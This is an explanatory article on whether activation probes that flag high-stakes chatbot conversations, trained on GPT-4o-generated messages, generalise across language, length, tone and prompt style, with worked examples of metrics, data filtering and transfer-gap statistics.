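# Do high-stakes probes trained on synthetic data generalise across language, length, tone and prompt style?

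## High-stakes probes and what it means for one to generalise

A high-stakes probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a large language model and estimates whether the conversation the model is processing could lead to serious harm. A company that runs a chatbot may want to monitor the conversations that matter most, but running another language model over every message is expensive. A probe adds almost no expense because it uses numbers the chatbot has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that its main probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or a piece of one). A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion.

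Labelled conversations of this kind are scarce, so McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 messages generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A probe trained only on short, polite English messages might fail on messages that are long, angry or in Hindi. McKenzie and colleagues ran the one direct test of this and found no significant effect of language, length, tone or prompt style on the probe's accuracy. But they ran it inside a single synthetic dataset, in which GPT-4o wrote and labelled both the training and the test messages. Newer studies of high-stakes probes have covered different questions. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, varied the number of synthetic examples, the model that wrote them and the detail of its instructions.

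### What counts as high-stakes

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes when its text indicates that the language model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Their usual examples are medical and investment advice. Two of their training messages are equally furious in tone but differ in their consequences. In the high-stakes message, the writer is angry about negligence that puts everyone at a construction site in danger. In the low-stakes message, the writer wants the group to stop arguing about where to have dinner.

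High-stakes also differs from harmful. Checkervarty treats stakes as a property of the situation and harmfulness as a property of the assistant's reply. Most of that study's test sets for harmfulness pair one user message with a harmful and a harmless answer, so the harmfulness label changes while the situation stays the same. A high-stakes flag marks a conversation in which a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the user asks for nothing improper, as with the person at the construction site. McKenzie and colleagues call the concept fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent, and in their data the label depends on GPT-4o's rating of the text.

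### From activations to a score

A standard transformer language model passes each token of its text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each layer then computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its vector at that layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, an activation is a list of 8,192 numbers.

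A token's activation can carry information about earlier tokens as well as the token itself. Within each layer, components called attention heads read from the residual streams of earlier tokens and write information from them into the current token's stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes in detail. Partway through the model, the activation at the word "stop" can therefore differ between a message about dinner and one about a falling crane. This means a probe can use context as well as vocabulary, though a given probe may not.

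In its simplest form, the probe is just a vector θ of 8,192 learned weights. For each token s, it multiplies each number in the activation a_s by the corresponding weight and adds up the results to get a score, z_s = θ·a_s. A pooling rule then combines the token scores into one score f for the whole text, and the sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts f into a number between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts θ to move these outputs towards the labels, 1 for high-stakes and 0 for low-stakes, and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind follow the same general method and describe its last step, comparing the output with a threshold τ. If the output exceeds τ, the system treats the text as positive and can act on it.

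Probes differ mainly in the pooling rule. The table gives the formulas McKenzie and colleagues used for a text of S tokens. The last column applies each rule to an invented three-token text with scores 4, 0 and −1, in which only the first token looks alarming.

| Probe | Score f for the whole text | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z_1 + … + z_S) / S | 1.0 |
| Maximum | max(z_1, …, z_S) | 4.0 |
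| Last token | z_S | −1.0 |
| Softmax | Σ w_s z_s, where w_s = exp(z_s/φ) / Σ_t exp(z_t/φ) | 2.0 (with φ = 5) |
| Attention | Σ w_s v_s, where w_s = exp(q_s) / Σ_t exp(q_t), q_s = θ_q·a_s and v_s = θ_v·a_s | −0.4 (with q = 0, 0, 2) |

The mean probe weights every token equally, so one alarming word in a long text has little effect on its score. The maximum probe uses only the highest token score. The last-token probe scores only the final position, so it depends on the language model having carried the relevant context to that position.

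The softmax probe takes a weighted average of the token scores, giving higher scores more weight. The result approaches the maximum score as the temperature φ nears zero, and the mean as φ becomes very large. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5.

The attention probe, taken from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), learns two vectors instead of one. θ_v scores each token, and θ_q determines how much that score counts. In the example, the third token has a low score but a large weight, so it outweighs the alarming first token. The softmax probe cannot produce that result, because its weight for a token always rises with the token's score.

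After the sigmoid, the maximum probe would give this text 0.98 and the last-token probe 0.27. These numbers only illustrate the rules, because real probes of different types each learn their own weights. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a sixth rule, the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores over every run of 40 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. They used the attention probe in their test of language, length, tone and style.

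Their main probes all read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They picked the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic training data: split the data into five parts, train on four, measure accuracy on the fifth, rotate until every part has had its turn, and compare the averages across layers. (The curve they published peaks at layer 30. The choice of 31 came from an earlier run.)

Layer 31 was chosen using text written by GPT-4o, and another layer might suit other text better. The synthetic set used for that choice includes all the languages, lengths, tones and styles, so a probe trained only on English and tested on Hindi still reads a layer that Hindi examples helped to select. This probably matters little, because one choice among 80 layers carries little information, but the test variation is not completely unseen.

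### Accuracy, ranking and thresholds

Three metrics describe how well a probe does, and a probe can do well on one and poorly on another. The table below shows ten messages, five high-stakes and five low-stakes, with invented probe outputs in the middle column.

| | Original outputs | All outputs halved |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.475, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |
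| Low-stakes messages | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, with a new threshold | 60% | 60% |
| TPR at the old threshold of 0.75 | 60% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of messages that the probe classifies correctly at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe correctly classifies four of the five high-stakes messages and four of the five low-stakes ones, so its accuracy is 80%.

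AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random high-stakes message scores above a random low-stakes one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The ten messages form 25 pairs of one high-stakes and one low-stakes message, and the high-stakes message scores higher in 23 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

TPR at 1% FPR is stricter. It is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of high-stakes messages that the probe flags, when the threshold is set to keep the false positive rate (FPR), the share of low-stakes messages that it flags, to at most 1%. With only five low-stakes messages, that limit allows no false positives, so the threshold must be above 0.70. At a threshold of 0.75, the probe catches three of the five high-stakes messages.

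The strict measure matters because serious cases are usually rare in real traffic. Suppose that 100 messages in 10,000 are high-stakes. The threshold of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 20% here, which produces 1,980 false alarms alongside 80 correct ones. At a rate of 1%, there are 99 false alarms alongside 60 correct ones. Plain accuracy is misleading on such traffic, because a classifier that never flags anything scores 99%. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their evaluation sets half and half, but balanced accuracy still doesn't show how a probe behaves when almost every message is harmless.

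The right-hand column of the table shows what would happen if the same ten messages were written in a style that halved each of the probe's outputs. The order of the messages would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, but at the old threshold of 0.5 the probe would miss every high-stakes message. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would bring accuracy back to 80%.

This happens with real probes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a compliance detector across 20 domains by fitting the detector and its threshold on one domain and applying them to another. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate gave a median rate of 7% on other domains, which is tolerable, but in the worst 5% of domain pairs the rate was 26% or more. Even with a sound threshold, a probe with a high AUROC can miss many cases. One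 monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases at its threshold for 5% false positives.

The test of language, length, tone and style measures accuracy. Steady accuracy is somewhat more impressive than a steady AUROC, because accuracy at a fixed threshold drops if either the ranking gets worse or the threshold no longer fits. Accuracy doesn't show how many high-stakes cases the probe would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

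### Three meanings of "generalise"

Researchers use the word "generalise" for at least three achievements, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The least demanding kind of generalisation is success on new examples of the same sort, which is measured by shuffling a dataset, training on one part and testing on the rest. A good score rules out mere memorisation but little else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task in which a classifier must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and the test pictures, the object's location is correlated with its category. A classifier can therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, and the test score doesn't show which it used. A standard neural network trained on the pictures learned to use location.

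It is harder for a probe to succeed when a surface property changes but the rule for the label stays the same. For example, a message that is high-stakes in English is still high-stakes when translated into Hindi. Each value of such a property, such as Hindi for language or angry for tone, is a variation. The natural measure of this generalisation is the transfer gap, which is the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the same variation, minus the accuracy of a probe trained on a different variation and tested on that same one. If a probe trained on Hindi scored 96% on Hindi messages and a probe trained on English scored 93% on them, the gap would be three percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation.

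The hardest form of generalisation is success on data where a shortcut no longer works. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the property the probe is supposed to detect. Suppose the high-stakes messages GPT-4o writes tend to sound urgent and the low-stakes ones do not. A probe that measures urgency would do well on new messages from the same dataset. It could do equally well on Hindi messages as on English ones if GPT-4o's high-stakes Hindi also sounds urgent and the language model represents urgency similarly in both languages. But it would flag the quarrel about dinner as high-stakes and miss a calm question from someone who has just mixed two cleaning products and feels dizzy.

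To expose a shortcut, an experimenter has to deliberately break its link with the label. In the toy case, a rule that counts white pixels would fail on a test set with random object sizes. Changing the language of a message does not break the link unless the shortcut depends on the language.

"Out-of-distribution" data is any data from a different source or process than the training data, such as transcripts of real medical conversations for a probe trained on GPT-4o's prose. Such data can differ in vocabulary, length, topic and the strength of every shortcut all at once. A good score on it is encouraging, but we can't infer from that score which of these changes the probe could handle individually.

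## How the synthetic training data were written, varied and labelled

McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages. The results relied too heavily on particular words, which a probe could have used as a shortcut, so they replaced the single request with a pipeline. GPT-4o first invents situations, then writes messages that someone in each situation might send to a chatbot, and then rates the messages so that the researchers can drop the unclear ones. A full run takes about three hours.

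### From a situation to a message

For each combination of a topic, a user role and an impact factor, GPT-4o writes two situations of similar length, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. The impact factor is the way in which the situation is serious or trivial. The finished dataset has 44 topics, from pets to military espionage; 14 roles, such as students or security experts; and 17 impact factors, including financial consequences and mass impact.

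McKenzie and colleagues give a worked example in which the topic is the environment, the role is teachers and students, and the impact factor is permanent harm. In the high-stakes situation, a teacher and her class in a small coastal town find more and more dead fish on their weekly beach cleanup. They trace the problem to a chemical plant that is illegally releasing untreated waste into the sea, and the authorities step in before the damage becomes irreversible. In the low-stakes situation, students at a city school lose interest in their teacher's composting project and the composting slows down, but a plan to sell vegetables at a school market revives their enthusiasm.

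The two situations have the same topic and characters, but they differ in more than their stakes. Only the first has a crime, dead animals and government officials. The composting story also states that the stakes were relatively low. The probes don't train on these descriptions, but GPT-4o uses them to write the messages, so some of their wording may carry over. In the messages, "low" is one of the words that best predict a low-stakes label.

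For the next step, GPT-4o receives both situations at once and writes one message for each. The instructions set the tone, language, length and style of both messages. For the coastal town and the compost bin, they ask for a question in English from a user who sounds vulnerable, perhaps pleading or anxious. The two messages have to be as similar as possible while staying true to their situations. GPT-4o can also answer "refuse" if the request is confusing. An invented pair that follows these instructions might read:

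- "Please help, I'm so worried. My students keep finding dead fish near the chemical plant. How do I get someone to stop this?"
- "Please help, I'm so worried. My students keep forgetting the compost bin after lunch. How do I get them interested again?"

GPT-4o writes several messages for each situation, with different settings. For the polluted beach, it could write an angry statement in German or a polite question in Hindi. It writes each message from the description of the situation instead of translating the English question, so a comparison between English and Hindi also compares different wordings. A Hindi message based on an English description may also be quite unlike what a Hindi speaker would write about their own problem.

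### Scoring and filtering

A message may not reflect the stakes of the situation it was written for. For example, someone in the coastal town might only ask which gloves to bring to the next cleanup. McKenzie and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate each message, giving a short explanation and scores from 1 to 10 for stakes and confidence. They didn't define "high-stakes" or include any examples in the prompt, and they told GPT-4o to use its prior knowledge.

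The researchers discarded every message with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if their stakes scores were 1 to 3 and high-stakes if they were 8 to 10. The table applies these rules to the two invented questions and to two possible ratings of the question about gloves. Its scores are also invented.

| Message | Written for | Stakes | Confidence | Outcome |
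|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead fish near the plant | High-stakes situation | 9 | 9 | Kept as high-stakes |
| Forgotten compost bin | Low-stakes situation | 2 | 9 | Kept as low-stakes |
| Gloves for the cleanup | High-stakes situation | 4 | 8 | Discarded |
| Gloves for the cleanup, rated differently | High-stakes situation | 2 | 9 | Kept as low-stakes |

The last row follows from the labelling rule as McKenzie and colleagues state it, because the rule uses only the scores. That seems right for a monitor, which has to judge a conversation by its text.

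Dropping the middle scores gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the dataset easier than real traffic. Users write some messages that deserve a 5, and a deployed probe has to classify those too. Because the same filter applies to the training and test messages, accuracy on this dataset only measures how well a probe classifies clear cases.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings by hand on the existing datasets they used for evaluation, but not on the synthetic messages. If GPT-4o consistently overrates anything involving a hospital, for example, both the training labels and the test labels will contain that error. A probe that learned the error would then score higher on the test.

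For the last filter, McKenzie and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which predicts the label from how often each word occurs and ignores word order. They identified the words that most influenced its predictions and removed messages containing the most confounding ones. Words such as "safety", "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while words such as "minor", "simple", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

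The word "whiskers" suggests a limit of the paired design, which matches topics but not vocabulary. The two situations in each pair share a topic, so pets should appear about equally often in the high-stakes and low-stakes classes. But a low-stakes message about a cat can mention its whiskers, while a high-stakes one is more likely to mention poison or surgery.

In an online summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe the filter differently, saying that they removed the messages the classifier labelled most confidently. The two rules can remove different messages. If "emergency" is on the list of confounding words, the first rule removes every message that contains it. The second would keep such a message if enough other words suggested the opposite label, and would remove a message in which ten words each weakly suggested the same label. Either rule weakens the link between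 words and labels but doesn't eliminate it, and the paper reports that the classifier's accuracy on the training data is 88.9%.

The filter may also have worked better in English than in Hindi, German and French, so telling words in those three languages could have survived where their English equivalents did not. All the telling words the paper lists are English, as expected when most of the messages are in English. A Hindi word for "emergency" occurs in far fewer messages than the English word, so it has less influence on a classifier trained on all four languages together.

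### How many messages of each kind

The published counts add up to exactly 8,000 for each of the four properties.

| Property | Variations and number of messages |
|---|---|
| Language | English 4,862; Hindi 1,078; German 1,052; French 1,008 |
| Tone | Casual 2,295; overly polite 2,033; vulnerable 1,851; angry 1,821 |
| Style | Third person 1,924; character perspective 1,680; question 1,518; response to situation 1,501; prompt to a language model 1,377 |
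| Length | Very short (about 20 words) 2,940; short (about 50) 2,359; medium (about 100) 1,664; long (about 200) 1,037 |

The messages are spread fairly evenly across tones and styles, but not across languages or lengths. English accounts for 61% of the messages, and there are almost three times as many very short messages as long ones. Unless the experimenter equalised the training sets, a probe trained only on English would have nearly five times as much data as one trained only on French. If the French probe did worse, the smaller training set could be the reason.

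The table lists five styles, but the description of the transfer experiment lists four: questions, responses, third-person statements and prompts to a language model. It omits the character perspective, which covers 21% of the messages. It is unclear from the description whether these messages were left out of the experiment or counted under another style.

Crossing all the variations gives 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 320 combinations, or 25 messages per combination on average, but the real numbers must vary a lot. If the four properties were independent, there would be about 123 very short, casual, third-person messages in English, but only about five long, angry prompts in French. The dataset is therefore large enough to compare one property at a time, such as all the French messages against all the English ones. It is too small to show whether a probe fails on a particular combination, such as long,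 angry messages in Hindi, which real users may well write.

The counts for topics, roles and impact factors are harder to interpret. The topic counts add up to 11,006, so some messages must count towards more than one topic, and the list has overlapping entries such as "Journalism" and "Journalism and Media". The roles add up to 7,864 and the impact factors to 6,577. These totals don't affect the tests of language, length, tone and style, but they would make it harder to test a probe on topics absent from its training data.

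### What pairing achieves

GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes messages in pairs that share a tone, language, length and style. For example, it paired an anxious high-stakes message about dead fish with an anxious low-stakes message about compost. Before any filtering, then, half the messages in each tone come from high-stakes situations, and the same holds for each language, length and style. If GPT-4o had written the two kinds of message separately, it might have made most of the high-stakes ones anxious, and a probe could have learned to detect anxiety instead of stakes. With paired messages, a probe that detected only tone would do no better than guessing.

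Pairing balances only the features that the instructions control. GPT-4o may still write a more desperate message about the fish than about the compost, even though both messages count as vulnerable.

Filtering can upset the balance between high-stakes and low-stakes messages, because it removes messages one at a time. If a share h of a variation's high-stakes messages and a share l of its low-stakes messages survive the filters, the high-stakes share of what remains is h / (h + l). For example, GPT-4o might find an angry message about dinner plans more serious than a calm one and give it a 4, so the filters would remove it. If 90% of the angry high-stakes messages survived but only 75% of the angry low-stakes ones, 55% of the remaining angry messages would be high-stakes.

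The published counts show that some pairs lost a message. Both messages in a pair have the same tone, so if every pair were complete, each tone would have an even number of messages. All four tone counts are odd, so at least one message in each tone has lost its partner, though the real number could be anywhere from a handful to thousands. The filters are the obvious cause, but the exact total of 8,000 suggests that the researchers may also have trimmed a larger set to a round number.

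McKenzie and colleagues don't give the number of high-stakes and low-stakes messages in each variation, so readers can't tell how well the balance was preserved. A moderate imbalance would do little harm, because tone or language alone could predict stakes well in this dataset only if the imbalance were severe. For example, if 60% of the angry messages were high-stakes and 60% of the casual ones were low-stakes, a probe that detected only tone would be 60% accurate on these messages.

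### The split between training and test messages

McKenzie and colleagues divided the synthetic data into training, validation and test splits. For the transfer experiment, they trained probes on parts of the training split and tested them on parts of the test split. They don't give the size of the test split in their description of the data. It is unclear whether the 8,000 messages include it, because in one figure caption they describe the synthetic training dataset alone as having around 8,000 samples.

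The dataset's size limits how small a transfer gap the experiment can detect. If the test split were a fifth of the 8,000 messages, it would contain about 200 in French, and a measured accuracy of 95% on those 200 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way (at the 95% confidence level). If the split were a tenth, the margin would be more than four points. The experiment could easily fail to detect a real loss of two points between languages.

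The synthetic test messages are very similar to the training messages. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)) over the tokens w, where P and Q are the token frequencies in two sets of text. It equals zero when the frequencies are identical. The divergence is 0.02 between the synthetic test and training splits, and ranges from 0.82 to 2.50 for the existing datasets that they also used for testing.

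We would expect such a low value if the researchers split the data randomly, but they could have assigned either whole situations or individual messages to each split. Assigning whole situations would have kept every message about the polluted beach on the same side. The researchers describe no rule for keeping a situation together, and their description doesn't establish which method they used.

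If each message were assigned to a split separately, the test situations would rarely be absent from the training data. Suppose each situation had four messages and each message had an 80% chance of going into training. A test message would then have a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of sharing its situation with at least one training message.

This would change what a successful transfer from English to Hindi means. A probe trained on English might have learned to associate dead fish and a chemical plant with the high-stakes label. It could then classify a Hindi message about the same beach correctly by detecting those details. That would still be a kind of generalisation across languages, but it wouldn't show that the probe can correctly classify unfamiliar situations described in Hindi, which a monitor has to do.

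Dividing pairs between the training and test splits could instead lower the measured accuracy. Suppose the training split contained the anxious question about dead fish and the test split contained its partner about compost. A probe that had merely memorised "anxious teacher, environmental topic" as high-stakes would misclassify the partner. Having messages about the same situation in both splits could raise the measured accuracy, and this effect is probably stronger, because such messages share far more detail than the two halves of a pair do. It would raise accuracy both when the training and test languages match and when they differ, so accuracy could fall only slightly between languages but much more on new situations.

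## The main experiment: training on one language, length, tone or style and testing on another

McKenzie and colleagues varied language, length, tone and prompt style because each could confound the high-stakes label. In an appendix, they test for this by training an attention probe on a single variation from the training split, such as the French messages, and measuring its accuracy on each variation of the same property in the test split. They conclude that none of the four properties significantly affects the probe's accuracy.

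The appendix lists the variations, states the conclusion and shows the accuracies in one figure. McKenzie and colleagues judged the transfer to be good, but they quote no accuracies in the text, so readers can't tell from it whether accuracy typically fell by half a percentage point or by four. All accuracies in the worked examples below are invented.

Each probe trains for 10 epochs (passes through its training messages), while the main attention probe could train for up to 200. A French-only probe has two vectors of 8,192 weights each and at most 1,008 training messages, so it can usually fit every training label, if necessary by using quirks of individual messages. Stopping after ten epochs limits this. The experiment didn't test longer training, so a French-only probe trained for as long as the main one might do worse on Hindi because it relies more on those quirks, or better if ten epochs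 are too few to learn the concept properly.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix arranges the accuracies with the training variation in the rows and the test variation in the columns. An invented one for language might look like this, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on French | Tested on German | Tested on Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 95 | 95 | 91 |
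| French | 95 | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| German | 95 | 95 | 96 | 90 |
| Hindi | 94 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The training and test languages match along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Every other cell measures transfer from one language to another. If the experiment used four styles, the four properties together give 64 cells, of which 16 are matched and 48 measure transfer.

Write A_ij for the accuracy of a probe trained on variation i and tested on variation j. The transfer gap from i to j is then

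G_ij = A_jj − A_ij.

For English to Hindi, the gap is 93 − 91 = 2 points. Both numbers come from the Hindi column, so both probes were tested on the same messages.

Reading along the English row instead would overstate the loss from transfer as six points, from 97% to 91%. A probe trained on Hindi gets only 93% of the Hindi messages right, so four of the six points aren't due to transfer. The Hindi messages might be harder, or the language model might represent Hindi less clearly. Those four points would still matter to a company with Hindi-speaking users, but training the probe on Hindi wouldn't recover them.

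The gap also depends on the direction. In the table, it is two points for a probe trained on English and tested on Hindi, and three points for the reverse. The gap is negative if a probe trained on another language scores higher than the one trained on the test language.

One can summarise a matrix with k variations by averaging its k(k − 1) gaps. The twelve gaps in the table average 2.1 points, and the largest is 3. The largest gap matters as well as the average, because eleven gaps of zero and one of 25 would also average 2.1.

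Wagner (2024), in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, used a matrix of this kind across 18 datasets, training probes on one dataset and testing them on others. One test applied a probe trained to tell business news from sports news to statements about which of two numbers is larger. Moving from a French message about a polluted beach to a German one is a mild test by comparison. Wagner's main measure, recovered accuracy, likewise compares a transferred probe's accuracy with the accuracy attainable on the new dataset.

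### What "significant" means here

An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. McKenzie and colleagues don't mention a significance test, error bars or repeated training runs in the appendix text or the figure caption. Elsewhere in the study, they trained each probe three times from different random seeds to compare the pooling rules, and five times to measure the benefit of adding real examples, and they drew error bars in both cases.

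"Significant" in the appendix is therefore best read in its everyday sense, as a judgement that no effect in the figure looked large. That judgement is still informative, because the researchers are unlikely to have described a French probe as generalising well if it had fallen to 60% on Hindi.

If we tested all 48 transfer gaps at the usual 5% level, we'd expect two or three to be significant by chance even if none of the properties had any effect. A non-significant result wouldn't show that the effect is zero, because the test set may be too small to detect a real loss. To show that a probe transfers well, it is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say three points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below it.

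### How small a gap the experiment could detect

If a cell has true accuracy p and n independent test messages, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With an accuracy of 95% and 250 test messages, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 250) = 0.0138, so the margin is 2.7 percentage points either way. It would be 4.3 points with 100 messages and 1.4 with 1,000. Narrowing it to one point would take about 1,800 test messages in every variation.

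Including several messages about the same situation slightly widens the margin of error. If the probe misclassifies one message about the polluted beach, it will probably misclassify another, so two such messages carry less information than two unrelated ones. For n messages in clusters of m, where errors within a cluster have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With clusters of four and a correlation of 0.3, 250 messages have an effective sample size of only about 130, and the margin grows to 3.7 points.

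A transfer gap is the difference between two cells in the same column, each with its own sampling error. Both cells use the same test messages, so the gap depends only on the messages that exactly one of the two probes gets wrong. This allows a more precise comparison than testing the probes on different messages, which would give a gap between two cells at 95% accuracy a margin of error of about 3.8 points.

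Let b be the number of messages that only the transferred probe gets wrong, and c the number that only the matched probe gets wrong. For n test messages, the accuracy gap between the probes is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The table gives two invented cases with 250 Hindi messages. In both, the probe trained on Hindi makes 10 mistakes (96.0% accuracy) and the probe trained on English makes 18 (92.8%).

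| | Most mistakes shared | No mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Only the English-trained probe wrong (b) | 10 | 18 |
| Only the Hindi-trained probe wrong (c) | 2 | 10 |
| Transfer gap | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 95% interval | 0.5 to 5.9 points | −0.9 to 7.3 points |

The transfer matrix would be identical in the two cases, but the loss in the left-hand column is probably real, while chance could easily explain the one in the right-hand column. An exact test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the b + c messages at least this unevenly, which is 4% for the left-hand column and 19% for the right. This comparison requires each probe's answer to each message, so accuracies alone are not enough.

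The left-hand case also shows why significance is the wrong thing to look for. The loss is significant, but its interval extends to almost six points, so we can't tell from the test whether the loss is negligible or troublesome.

These intervals reflect only the random choice of test messages. Training also adds variation, since two probes trained on the same French messages from different random starting points will not make exactly the same mistakes. If retraining the French probe moved its accuracy on Hindi by two points, a two-point gap in a single run would mean little. Training every probe several times would show whether a gap is larger than the spread between runs, and this takes little compute for probes this small.

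Averages over many cells are more reliable than single cells. If each language had 250 test messages, the average gap for language would be based on 1,000, and a general loss of three points would probably show up even though a single gap of that size might not. A fall from 95% to 80% would be obvious even in a single cell, because it would mean 37 or 38 more mistakes in 250 messages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that no language, length, tone or style caused a large drop in the probe's performance, but poor evidence about losses of two or three points between any particular pair.

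### Unequal training sets

The appendix doesn't mention equalising the sizes of the training sets, so the English probe probably had over four times as much data as the Hindi one. Size differences matter less for tone and style, where the largest group is at most 1.4 times the size of the smallest.

The number of updates to the probe's weights is proportional to the number of training messages. According to the published settings, the attention probe processes 16 messages at a time and updates its weights after every four batches, or 64 messages. If all 8,000 messages belong to the training split, the English probe receives about 760 updates over ten passes and the French probe about 160.

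A larger training set can hide a transfer gap or create one, depending on the direction of transfer. Suppose that, with equal training sets, transfer between English and Hindi would lower accuracy by two points in either direction, and that extra English data raises the English probe's accuracy by two points on both languages. The measured gap from English to Hindi would be zero, because the extra data would offset the loss from training on the other language. The measured gap from Hindi to English would be four points, because the Hindi probe would be compared with the English probe, which had the extra data.

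Averaging the two directions recovers the true value if the English probe's advantage from extra training data is the same on both test sets. The sum of the two gaps is (A_HH − A_EH) + (A_EE − A_HE), where E stands for English and H for Hindi. The English probe's accuracy is added once (A_EE) and subtracted once (A_EH), so an equal advantage cancels out. But extra English data might help more on English than on Hindi, for instance by teaching the probe more English vocabulary. Cutting every training set to about 1,000 messages would avoid this problem.

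Some evidence suggests that training set size has only a modest effect. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the attention probe needed about 100 messages to outperform the simpler mean probe, and even the French set has ten times that many. But they used mixed training data and tested on existing datasets, so their result is only a rough guide to how much a French probe would gain from another 4,000 French messages.

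### A test that is almost too easy

The probes reach an AUROC above 0.99 on the synthetic test data. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences (a ceiling effect).

Suppose the probe's scores for high-stakes and low-stakes messages each follow a bell curve of the same width. An AUROC of 0.99 then means that the two averages are 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold gives 95% accuracy. At an AUROC of 0.90, the averages are 1.8 standard deviations apart and the best threshold gives about 82% accuracy.

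Now suppose that a change of language moves the two averages closer together by half a standard deviation. Accuracy falls by three points on the easy data, from 95% to 92%, and by more than seven on the harder data, from 82% to 74%. The averages move by the same amount in both cases, but on the easy data few messages lie close enough to the threshold for the change to affect their classification. An experiment with 250 test messages per variation could miss a loss of about three points.

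The filter had already removed the unclear messages, which are the ones most likely to cross the threshold when scores change slightly. A probe that sorts clear cases equally well in French and Hindi might still be less reliable in Hindi on an unclear one, such as a message about a mild but persistent headache.

Probes that score near the ceiling on synthetic data can do much worse on other data, and their ranking can change. The more recent *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) retrained several kinds of probe on the same synthetic data, using a smaller language model. On synthetic test messages, the attention probe scored 0.996 and the mean probe 0.993. On Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations between people and an AI assistant that often involve harmful requests, the attention probe fell to 0.755 and the mean probe to 0.774, so the mean probe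 now scored higher. Every probe in the comparison lost between 0.20 and 0.28.

McKenzie and colleagues' own probe, which uses activations from a much larger model, scores 0.95 on the same source, so such a large fall isn't inevitable. But the example shows that two probes can score almost the same on the synthetic messages and still differ noticeably, or even reverse their ranking, on other text. The same could be true of a probe trained on English and one trained on Hindi.

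### One property at a time

When a probe is trained on English and tested on Hindi, both sets of messages include all the tones, lengths and styles, so only the language changes. This isolates the effect of language, but it also makes the test easier, because the training data already includes angry messages, long messages and prompts to a language model.

None of the 48 transfers tests a probe on messages that differ from its training data in language, length and tone all at once. This could happen if a company wrote its own training data in a hurry, produced only short, casual English messages, and its chatbot then received a long, angry message in Hindi.

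Adding up the accuracy losses from separate changes may not predict the loss when the changes are combined. Suppose a probe gives a high-stakes message a score of 2.5 before the sigmoid, where any score above 0 counts as high-stakes at the usual threshold. Suppose also that each change of language, tone or length lowers the score by 1. The probe still classifies the message correctly after one change (1.5) or two (0.5), but misses it after all three (−0.5). Tests that changed one property at a time would have shown no loss of accuracy for this message.

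Changes can also interact. GPT-4o might use different conventions for anger in Hindi than in English, so a probe could work well on angry English and polite Hindi but not on angry Hindi. Two changes may also do less harm together than either does alone, if they affect the scores in opposite directions.

The published dataset is too small for this test. If length, tone and language are independent, it has only about 32 long, angry messages in Hindi. Even if all 32 were used for testing, a measured accuracy of 95% would have a margin of error of nearly eight points either way. The situation generator could fix this by producing a few hundred more in an afternoon.

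### How far each property varies

Even perfect results in the transfer matrix would show only that probes generalise across the variations tested. Hindi is the hardest test of the four languages because its script differs from that of English, French and German, but all four are Indo-European and have hundreds of thousands of books and web pages for a language model to learn from. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained probes on several open-source models in a range of languages. The probes were consistently much less accurate in low-resource languages, which have little available text, and their accuracy changed from layer to layer differently in different languages. A layer chosen using data that are 61% English might therefore work poorly for some languages, even if a probe on another layer could do well in them.

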